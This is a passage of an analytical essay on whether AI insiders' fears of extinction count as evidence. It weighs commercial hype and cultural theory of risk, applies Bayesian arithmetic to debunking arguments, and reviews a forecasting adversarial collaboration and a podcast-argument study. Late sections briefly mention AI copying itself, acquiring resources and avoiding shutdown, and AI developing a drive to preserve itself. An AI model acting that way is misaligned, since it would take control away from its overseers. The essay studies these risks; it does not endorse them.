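The evidence weighs against the idea that insiders invent their fears. Respondents to anonymous surveys, academics and people who gave up money to leave AI companies express the same alarm. Amodei was also working on AI safety by 2016, years before Anthropic existed. Still, no survey can rule out that a particular executive is lying.

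People without shares can still gain fame, donations or a job at a safety organisation by raising the alarm, and Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares have sold many copies of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Critics of the alarm have interests too, since Bender and Hanna have a book of their own and Sacks is a technology investor. But these motives poorly explain the median researcher's 5% estimate, because most survey respondents gained neither fame nor money from their answers.

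The most defensible claim is that company leaders are mostly sincere, but that business interests influence when they speak and which remedies they support. They rejected a pause but backed a statement that contained no demands, and they tend to prefer rules that also bind their competitors. Amodei says openly that a reputation for responsibility helps Anthropic recruit. Hype can help explain why the public hears so much about extinction from the companies building AI, and why those companies' proposals are much milder than their warnings. But hype cannot explain why researchers with no commercial stake give similar estimates.

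## Cultural theory and technology enthusiasts who fear AI

Even among people with no money at stake, some researchers fear that AI could cause extinction, while some longstanding critics of technology companies dismiss the idea. In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued that people fear whatever threatens the way they think society should be organised. Their cultural theory easily explains why an engineer who likes markets and machines would be relaxed about nuclear power, but it is harder to use it to explain why a similar engineer would think AI might kill everyone.

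### Four outlooks

Douglas described ways of life along two dimensions. "Group" is how much people depend on and identify with a collective. "Grid" is how much fixed ranks and roles limit what each person may do. Combining high or low group with high or low grid gives four outlooks.

| Outlook | Grid | Group | Typical attitude to danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical | High | High | Fears disorder and loss of respect for authority |
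| Egalitarian | Low | High | Fears harm from industry and powerful institutions |
| Individualist | Low | Low | Fears restrictions on trade and personal choice |
| Fatalist | High | Low | Thinks precautions are futile |

Kahan explains in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk* that blame connects these outlooks to people's fears. Calling an activity dangerous gives others a reason to restrict it and to condemn whoever profits from it. An individualist who admits that a factory's smoke is deadly concedes a case for regulating business. A hierarchist hears the same claim as an accusation that the people in charge are incompetent. Egalitarians already regard industry as a source of unfair inequality, so they find the claim easy to believe.

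The theory also covers campaign groups. According to The New York Review of Books, Douglas and Wildavsky thought a group chooses a cause that helps keep its members together. In one of their examples, described in *The role of worldviews in the governance of sustainable mobility*, the fairly hierarchical Sierra Club was willing to balance conservation against economic demands, while the more egalitarian Friends of the Earth stressed possible disasters. Safety researchers who met through web forums might fit this account, since a loose voluntary group has few other ways to keep its members. Staff at frontier laboratories fit it less well, because they have managers, salaries and valuable shares.

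Karl Dake, Wildavsky's doctoral student, turned the outlooks into questionnaire scales, using two opinion surveys of San Francisco and Oakland residents. Individualists agreed with statements such as "Private profit is the main motive for hard work". Egalitarians wanted a more equal distribution of wealth, and hierarchists favoured discipline and military strength. Dake added a fatalism scale later. In *Theories of Risk Perception*, Wildavsky and Dake (1990) reported that egalitarians saw more danger in technology than individualists and hierarchists did, as the theory predicts.

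James Flynn, Paul Slovic and C. K. Mertz (1994) found that white American men rated environmental health risks lower than white women and non-white men and women did. Most of the difference came from the roughly 30% of white men who thought the risks were extremely low. Melissa Finucane and colleagues found a similar "white male effect" in 2000, and *Culture, ethnicity and their impact on risk communication* cites later work that found the same among Asian men in the US.

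Kahan and colleagues think the effect comes from outlook. White men with hierarchical views have the most status to lose if people condemn industry or guns, so they have the strongest motive to think both are safe. In a survey of 1,800 Americans, the racial gap in perceived environmental risk disappeared once the team controlled for outlook, and the gender gap disappeared once they controlled for the extreme scepticism of hierarchical white men. Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, therefore prefers the term "white male hierarch individualist effect".

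### Are the worried insiders free-market technophiles?

Many AI insiders take talk of extinction seriously, while egalitarian critics of technology companies, such as Timnit Gebru and Meredith Whittaker, treat it as a distraction. Cultural theory suggests that these critics should fear AI most and that insiders should be calm, since most insiders are men who like technology, and they have a reputation for liking markets too.

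The stereotype of AI insiders as individualists who embrace technology and risk is only partly accurate. For *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (2023), O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues surveyed 3,524 US adults and 425 master's students who had just taken an AI course at Georgia Tech. The students were less sceptical of technology and less averse to risk than the public, but they were also less individualistic and more egalitarian.

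Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, do not fit the stereotype well either. In 2024 about 69% of them were men and 75% were white. But of those who described their politics in 2022, roughly 77% were on the left or centre-left, 6% were libertarians and 3% were right of centre.

Free-market views are more common among rationalists, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky's web forum LessWrong. In the forum's *2022 Survey Results*, 34% of respondents were libertarians, 27% liberals and 16% social democrats. A year later, liberals led with 32% and libertarians had fallen to 25%, according to the prediction market page *What will be the most popular political affiliation*. Both surveys used small volunteer samples, with 186 responses in 2022 and 558 in 2023 (Screwtape, 2024, *2023 Survey Results*), so the change may only reflect who answered.

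People can vote for the left without being egalitarian in Douglas's sense. But if many worried insiders do lean egalitarian, Kahan's account gives no reason to expect them to be as calm about risk as hierarchical white men. That makes their worry less puzzling, but it does not explain why people so enthusiastic about technology fear AI, or why the critics do not.

Opinion also varies widely within these communities. *The General Social Survey and the ACX Survey* reports that 43% of readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten, which is popular with rationalists, were somewhat or extremely worried about existential risk from AI in 2025, while 35% were not very worried or not worried at all. If the readers share an outlook, that outlook cannot explain their disagreement. Some market-friendly technologists dismiss the danger, as the theory predicts. In *The Stories We Govern By*, Oldenburg and Papyshev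 treat accelerationists, who want to unleash AI, as a separate camp from both the believers in existential risk and the critical scholars.

### Three attempts to rescue the theory

Individualists might fear superhuman AI because it threatens individual autonomy. Nobody could compete in a market or run their own life if machines made every important decision. If this is right, individualists who expect such machines should fear a takeover more than egalitarians who also expect them, and should worry less about AI that only widens inequality. *Will AI Take My Job?* (2025) offers slight support for this, citing research showing that right-leaning people worry more about cultural threats and loss of control, and left-leaning people more about labour rights and inequality.

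However, many of the most worried people want governments to control AI companies or halt their work, and according to the theory, individualists resist believing in dangers that would justify such controls. An individualist could accept the controls as the lesser evil, but only if they already thought the danger was very large, which is the belief the theory was supposed to explain.

A second possibility is that the critics reject this danger because of who promotes it and whom it leaves unblamed. Executives can look responsible when they warn about a future machine, whereas complaints about biased software or exploited workers blame them for present harms. If this explanation is right, egalitarians should take extinction more seriously when a trade union tells them that reckless billionaires are gambling with everyone's lives. Researchers could test this by giving egalitarians the same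 argument with different authors and different culprits, and the explanation would fail if neither change affected their views. The explanation may also be unnecessary. Critics such as Emily Bender and Alex Hanna doubt that AI can do what its makers say, which is a reason to dismiss a takeover whatever one's outlook.

A third way to reconcile cultural theory with enthusiasts' fear of AI is that people who believe in AI's power find both large benefits and large harms credible, so enthusiasm and fear go together. This fits the large share of AI scientists who see both high risks and high benefits, and the LEAP experts' higher estimates for rapid progress. But PsyPost's *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI's risks* describes a German survey in which the perceived likelihood of AI scenarios was barely related to their perceived risks or benefits. This is weak evidence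 against the explanation, because expecting a particular scenario is different from expecting AI to become extremely powerful.

This third explanation seems the best, but it mostly replaces cultural theory rather than defending it, because people's fears would depend mainly on a factual belief about what AI will be able to do. It also fits the contrast with nuclear power, whose benefits and dangers are not linked in this way.

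Any of these ideas can be tested if someone states its predictions before looking at the data. But if defenders of the theory choose among them after seeing the data, they can say that a fearful individualist is protecting autonomy and a calm one is protecting business, and no individualist's opinion could count against the theory. Suppose fear and calm are equally likely under both this theory and a rival theory in which outlook is irrelevant. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so a fearful individualist supports neither theory over the other.

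Kahan makes a similar complaint about Dake's scales. One person can score as both a hierarchist and an egalitarian, so the theory makes no definite prediction about what that person will fear. But Kahan also argues that the theory need not predict, independently of a society's history, which risks its members will fight about. That is reasonable for explaining why guns divide Americans and not some other nation, but less helpful for a new technology with hardly any history.

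### How much can outlook explain?

Even where the theory predicts the right pattern, the effect may be too small to explain the insiders' alarm. Sjöberg (1998), in *World Views, Political Attitudes and Risk Perception*, gave Dake's questions to 141 members of a church organisation in Fresno, California. The results resembled Dake's, and egalitarianism correlated at 0.36 with concern about the dangers of technology. But on average, answers to the questions explained only 9.3% of the variation in people's concern about 36 social problems and 3.4% of the variation in their ratings of 51 risks. Dake had reported only the statistically significant correlations, which made people's outlook seem more important.

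People's tendency to rate risks highly overall was a better predictor. Together with trust and general dissatisfaction, this tendency explained 48% of the variation in the risk ratings, and adding outlook raised the figure by less than one percentage point. Sjöberg concluded that cultural theory "simply is wrong".

Kahan responds that Dake's scales measured outlook badly. Sjöberg had already considered this and calculated that correcting for unreliable scales would raise the typical result in a set of mostly European studies from 5% to only 7%. But Kahan's team changed the scales themselves. One runs from hierarchy to egalitarianism and the other from individualism to communitarianism, so nobody can be at both ends of the same scale. With these scales, outlook predicted views on several risks better than education, income, personality or political ideology did. *Prediction vs. Inference*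 (2013), a critical blog post, quotes Kahan as saying that outlook accounted for 45% of the variance in perceptions of one risk.

To see roughly what these percentages would mean for AI, suppose, as in the selection model, that people's estimates have a median of 1% and a standard deviation of 2 in log-odds. If outlook explains a share *R*² of the variation, the estimates of a group whose outlook is *d* standard deviations from the average will differ from the average estimate by about 2*dR* in log-odds.

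| Share of variation explained | Median of a group one standard deviation away | Distance needed for a median of 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 3.4% (Sjöberg, risk ratings) | 1.4% | 4.5 standard deviations |
| 9.3% (Sjöberg, social concerns) | 1.8% | 2.7 standard deviations |
| 45% (Kahan, one risk) | 3.7% | 1.2 standard deviations |

AI researchers would need an extremely unusual outlook to reach 5% for this reason alone if Sjöberg's figures are right, but a fairly ordinary difference in outlook would be enough if Kahan's are. Sjöberg mentions one exception, a study by Stanley Rothman and Robert Lichter in which two ideological scales explained more than 40% of the variation in how risky American elites thought nuclear power was. Those elites ranged from military leaders to liberal media figures, so they probably disagreed more than the general public does. AI insiders and their critics may disagree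 about as much as those elites did.

Kahan's side has good experimental evidence from nanotechnology. His team studied 1,850 Americans, most of whom had heard little or nothing about it. Among those given no information, about 61% of both hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians thought the benefits outweighed the risks. Among those who read the same balanced description, 86% of hierarchical individualists thought so, compared with 23% of egalitarian communitarians.

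People who already knew about nanotechnology were more likely to be hierarchical individualists, and they also rated nuclear power, guns and genetically modified food as low risks. Cultural theory therefore suggests that a new technology will first attract people inclined to think it safe. This may well have happened in nuclear engineering, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with AI researchers' high estimates of catastrophe risk.

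AI also divides the American public differently from most technologies. O'Shaughnessy and colleagues found that individualists were more favourable to AI, as they are to most technologies, but so were egalitarians, who are usually more wary. Perhaps egalitarians hoped that automated decisions would be fairer than human ones. The statistical model explained 11% of the variation in people's expectations of AI's benefits for society without cultural values, and 26% with them. But one of the four values was scepticism about technology, which the survey measured partly with the statement "I am worried about where all this technology is leading", so it would obviously help to predict what people think of AI.

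Newer surveys have mostly measured politics rather than cultural outlook, and politics seems to matter little. *Trust, Experience, and Innovation* (2025) found that neither party affiliation nor being white was related to Americans' concern about AI, though women were consistently more concerned than men. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), left-right ideology did not strongly predict what kind of AI regulation people wanted.

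Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026), in *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception*, interpret their results as support for cultural theory. They sorted 5,255 US adults into four types by their views on AI, and 29% fell into the most alarmed type. People who were more concerned about AI also saw more serious driving hazards in their communities, which the researchers attribute to shared worldviews. But their analysis used political ideology and demographics, not scales of cultural outlook, and the general tendency to rate risks highly that Sjöberg described would produce the same pattern. Douglas and Wildavsky wanted to explain why people fear some dangers and ignore others, so finding that the same people worry about both AI and speeding drivers is poor evidence for their theory.

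None of these surveys compared outlook with estimates of extinction risk. A direct test would give AI researchers and their critics Kahan's two scales, then ask how capable they expect AI to become and how likely they think extinction is. If people who expected equally capable AI gave similar probabilities regardless of outlook, their expectations about capability would explain the estimates better than outlook would, although outlook might still influence those expectations.

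## How much insiders' alarm should count as evidence

Selection, social contagion, hype and cultural outlook could all make people fear AI whether or not it is dangerous. Ignoring the insiders' alarm for this reason relies on a debunking argument, which tries to discredit a belief by explaining where it came from. Such arguments work only under fairly strict conditions.

### When the origin of a belief discredits it

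The origin of a belief often has no bearing on whether it is true. Guy Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) discusses the suggestion that Karl Marx wrote about alienation because he had an agonizing skin disease. Even if that explanation is right, anyone who wants to reject Marx's claims has to find a flaw in his reasons for them. Dismissing them because of the disease would commit the genetic fallacy, which confuses the cause of a belief with the reasons for it.

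An outsider who can follow the insiders' arguments should therefore judge the arguments. But many outsiders can't, and instead treat the insiders' opinion as a kind of instrument reading. For them the origin of the opinion matters, and the debunking argument goes like this:

1. Something unconnected with the real danger caused the insiders' alarm.
2. The insiders would therefore be just as alarmed if AI were safe.
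3. So their alarm is no evidence that AI is dangerous.

The third step follows from the second, but the second follows from the first only if the unconnected cause explains the alarm completely. A thermometer hanging in the sun reads too high, but it reads higher on hot days than on cold ones. Similarly, a safety researcher who entered the field out of fear might still have calmed down if ten years of experiments had gone well. Vavova argues in *Irrelevant Influences* (2018) that learning about such an influence sometimes undermines a belief, but not always.

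If insiders' alarm were completely discredited as evidence, outsiders should return to whatever they believed before they heard it. They would have no new reason to think AI is safe.

The argument applies equally to calm experts. Selection and career interests may have made many reactor engineers calm whether or not reactors were safe. Anyone who dismisses worried AI researchers because of selection should also discount the calm engineers who made those researchers look unusual. AI researchers who see no danger have salaries and reputations at stake too. Someone who finds bias only among opponents probably hasn't looked carefully for it on their own side. *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)* (Ballantyne, 2015) examines how often people can rationally keep a belief by attributing bias to those who disagree.

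### How far alarm should move a probability

A distortion usually weakens evidence without destroying it, and Bayes' rule shows by how much. Suppose an outsider starts with a 5% chance that the risk from AI is high. (This is the outsider's confidence in a claim about the risk, not the 5% chance of catastrophe that AI researchers gave.) Suppose also that insiders would be alarmed with probability 0.9 if the risk were high and 0.3 if it were low. The likelihood ratio is then 3, and after learning that insiders are alarmed, the outsider should put the chance that the risk is high at

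(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) ≈ 14%

Now suppose that selection, contagion and hype would produce alarm with probability 0.8 even if the risk were low. The likelihood ratio falls to 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1, and the outsider should raise their estimate only from 5% to about 5.6%.

| Chance of alarm if the risk is low | Likelihood ratio | Outsider's new estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | 32% |
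| 0.3 | 3 | 14% |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 8.7% |
| 0.8 | 1.1 | 5.6% |
| 0.9 | 1 | 5% |

The debunking argument is right only in the last row, where insiders would be equally alarmed in either case.

To turn these figures into a chance of catastrophe, suppose a high risk means 20% and a low one means 0.1%. Before considering the insiders' alarm, the outsider's overall estimate is 1.1%, because a high risk is hard to rule out without an operating record. The alarm raises the estimate to 2.8% without the distortions and to 1.2% with them.

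All these inputs are guesses, because nobody has measured how often insiders are alarmed about technologies that turn out to be safe.

The same arithmetic applies to reassurance. Suppose a reactor engineer would call reactors safe with probability 0.9 if they were safe and 0.8 if they were dangerous. An outsider who gives a 5% chance that reactors are dangerous should lower that estimate only to 4.5% after hearing the engineer's reassurance. But if the engineer calls reactors dangerous, the outsider should nearly double the estimate, to 9.5%, because a warning is twice as likely if the danger is real. A warning from someone with a career interest in reassuring people is therefore stronger evidence than reassurance from the same person.

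### Whose opinion to ask for

An outsider can learn more from expert opinion by asking people who are little affected by a particular bias. University researchers own few shares in AI companies, so hype is a poor explanation for their answers, though they may still have picked up their colleagues' opinions. Researchers who have barely thought about AI risk can't have entered the field because of it. Most superforecasters work outside AI. Agreement between groups with different biases is stronger evidence than agreement among many people with the same bias, because opinions from a shared source should count only once.

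An unbiased opinion counts as evidence only if it also depends on the facts. If a researcher with no stake in AI would answer "5%" to any frightening question, that answer is worthless as evidence. The people least exposed to selection and contagion often know the least about the subject.

Choosing people by their forecasting record doesn't solve this problem yet. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions from its 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks, and the correlations were all close to zero. The best short-range forecasters were about as worried as the worst. Individual forecasters also failed to beat two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend.

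### Eight weeks of argument

If one side of the dispute has better evidence, it should be able to persuade the other. In April and May 2023 the institute tested this with an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, 2024).

The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two subject experts, all of whom had given extinction from AI less than a 1% chance in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, had recommended or approved them. The organisers picked people who disagreed strongly, so the size of the gap between the groups is not evidence about experts in general, and the more interesting result is whether the gap shrank.

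The sceptics read arguments for taking the risk seriously and questioned specialists from Google DeepMind and elsewhere. Every two weeks each participant had a video call with someone from the other camp, and they tried to summarise each other's views. Over the eight weeks the median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median concerned participant put in 31.

The participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The definition covered only extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

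| Group | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The concerned group's median estimate was 250 times the sceptics' at the start and 167 times at the end. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but three of the six cited policy responses to AI as their reason. GPT-4 had just come out, and regulators were starting to react. So some of the small convergence came from the news rather than the other side's arguments.

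Misunderstanding is not a good explanation for the remaining gap. In a survey at the end, each camp's summary of the other's best arguments closely matched what the other camp had written. A few participants still complained that their opponents had misunderstood them, and deeper understanding may take longer than two months.

Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much either. The participants and organisers came up with about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's minds, and the group made forecasts on the most promising. Of these, the question that would reduce disagreement most was whether METR or a similar organisation would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown in the real world. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would on average narrow the gap by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage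 points to 21.5. Most of that would come from concerned participants becoming less worried if the evaluators found nothing.

The median sceptic gave this finding a 1% chance and would raise their estimate of the risk of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1% if it were made. A 1% chance of the finding now looks low given METR's findings about rogue deployments, although these probably don't meet the question's third condition, avoiding shutdown.

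The two camps agreed surprisingly well about the distant future. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance, and the median concerned participant 88%, that AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group 40%, to a set of very bad outcomes from AI within the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the population and widespread misery. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, and the median sceptic in 2450.

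They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it is to kill everybody, and how well society would respond to warnings. Disagreement about how hard it is to kill the last survivors can't explain the whole gap, because the median estimates for AI killing more than 60% of humanity were still 1% and 32%.

These forecasts came from different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species, such as humans, has often wiped out less intelligent ones.

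### What the arguments turn on

A much larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), also traced the dispute to ideas about how AI will develop and behave. The paper, first released in December 2025 and since revised, analysed 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, an interview show. The researchers used several language models to extract guests' arguments about AI, including unstated premises, and to sort the premises into five types. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196.

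For existential risk, the researchers paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one from a different speaker, which gave 9,182 pairs. The conclusions contradicted each other in 82% of the pairs. The researchers then used the models to look for the "root" disagreements in each pair, those that would remain even if the speakers settled all the others. If people disagreed equally often about every type of premise, the last two columns of this table would match.

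| Type of premise | Example | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Good AI systems can contain a bad one | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecast | Superhuman AI will arrive gradually | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Factual | No complex software has stayed free of bugs | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Evaluative | Human extinction is unacceptable | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitional | What it means to control an AI | 5.5% | 4.1% |

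Causal claims and forecasts account for about two-thirds of the root disagreements. Value judgments and facts about the present make up a smaller share of these disagreements than of the premises. In one pair, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks the risk is effectively zero, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve slowly enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a serious failure.

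Field found a similar division among AI experts. Those who expected future AI to be a tool without goals of its own also tended to think that people could always switch it off and that warnings of catastrophe were overstated. Others saw advanced AI as an agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself. A person's view of what AI is seems to determine several of their other opinions.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of experts, and the reasons people give in an interview may not be what convinced them. A guest who became worried because respected colleagues were worried will still defend the fear with causal claims and forecasts. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the reasoning people expressed, so their results show where the arguments conflict but can't rule out that the beliefs spread from person to person or came from cultural outlook.

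### Why sharing evidence did not end the dispute

Some stubbornness is normal in adversarial collaborations. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of surveyed scholars who had taken part in one said they or their opponents had changed their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated.

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* describes a theorem by the mathematician Robert Aumann. Two perfectly rational people must have the same estimate if they start with the same prior and each knows the other's current estimate and knows that both are rational. People who keep disagreeing must therefore fail to meet at least one of these conditions. The AI forecasters knew one another's numbers, so they most likely disagreed because they started with different priors or didn't trust one another's reasoning.

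This result counts against one version of the privileged-insight account. If the concerned participants had known facts or arguments that would alarm any sensible person, the sceptics' median should have risen by more than 0.02 percentage points. But the result is weak evidence of what laboratory staff know in 2026, because the project took place three years earlier and did not examine secret models. Insiders might also have a feel for AI that they can't put into words, though outsiders couldn't easily tell it from prejudice.

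Simple contagion explains the results no better. If people drifted towards the opinions around them, two months with opponents should have pulled both groups' means towards about 14%, but it did not. A more selective contagion, in which people defer only to those they already trust, fits the results well. One crux was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers would halve their own risk estimates by 2030. If they did, the median concerned participant's estimate would drop from 25% to 6%.

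Rosenberg and colleagues think participants would mostly infer that the trusted researchers had learned something important, which is a sensible reason to update. But the 11 concerned forecasts may depend heavily on a few people's judgment, so an outsider shouldn't count them as 11 independent pieces of evidence. Karger and colleagues found another sign of insularity in the 2022 tournament, where the participants most convinced of AI risk overestimated how worried everyone else was. They suspect that people look for evidence that confirms their views when no result will soon prove them wrong.

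A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* suggested that the concerned camp relies on longer arguments because it has to explain why the future will break with the past, while sceptics can simply point to the past. Pessimists on the podcast did use slightly more premises than optimists (5.85 on average, against 5.47). Another reader agreed that this was probably the explanation, but replied that a long argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade intelligent people with good forecasting records. The reader added that the concerned have more reason to be biased, since they would be among the most important people in history if they were right. This reply has some merit, but the sceptics' records come mainly from short-range questions, and superforecasters did worse than specialists at predicting AI progress.

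An outsider who can't tell which camp is right might weight the two equally. The average of 20% and 0.12% is about 10%, but averaging the log-odds gives only 1.7%. The first method suits someone who thinks one camp is right and the other wrong, while the second suits someone who sees both figures as noisy estimates of the same quantity. Neither average represents AI experts in general, because the organisers chose people from the extremes. For some decisions the difference may not matter much. One of the sceptics wrote that governments should respond the same way to a 1% chance of 60% of humanity dying as to a 25% chance, since both were "too damn high".
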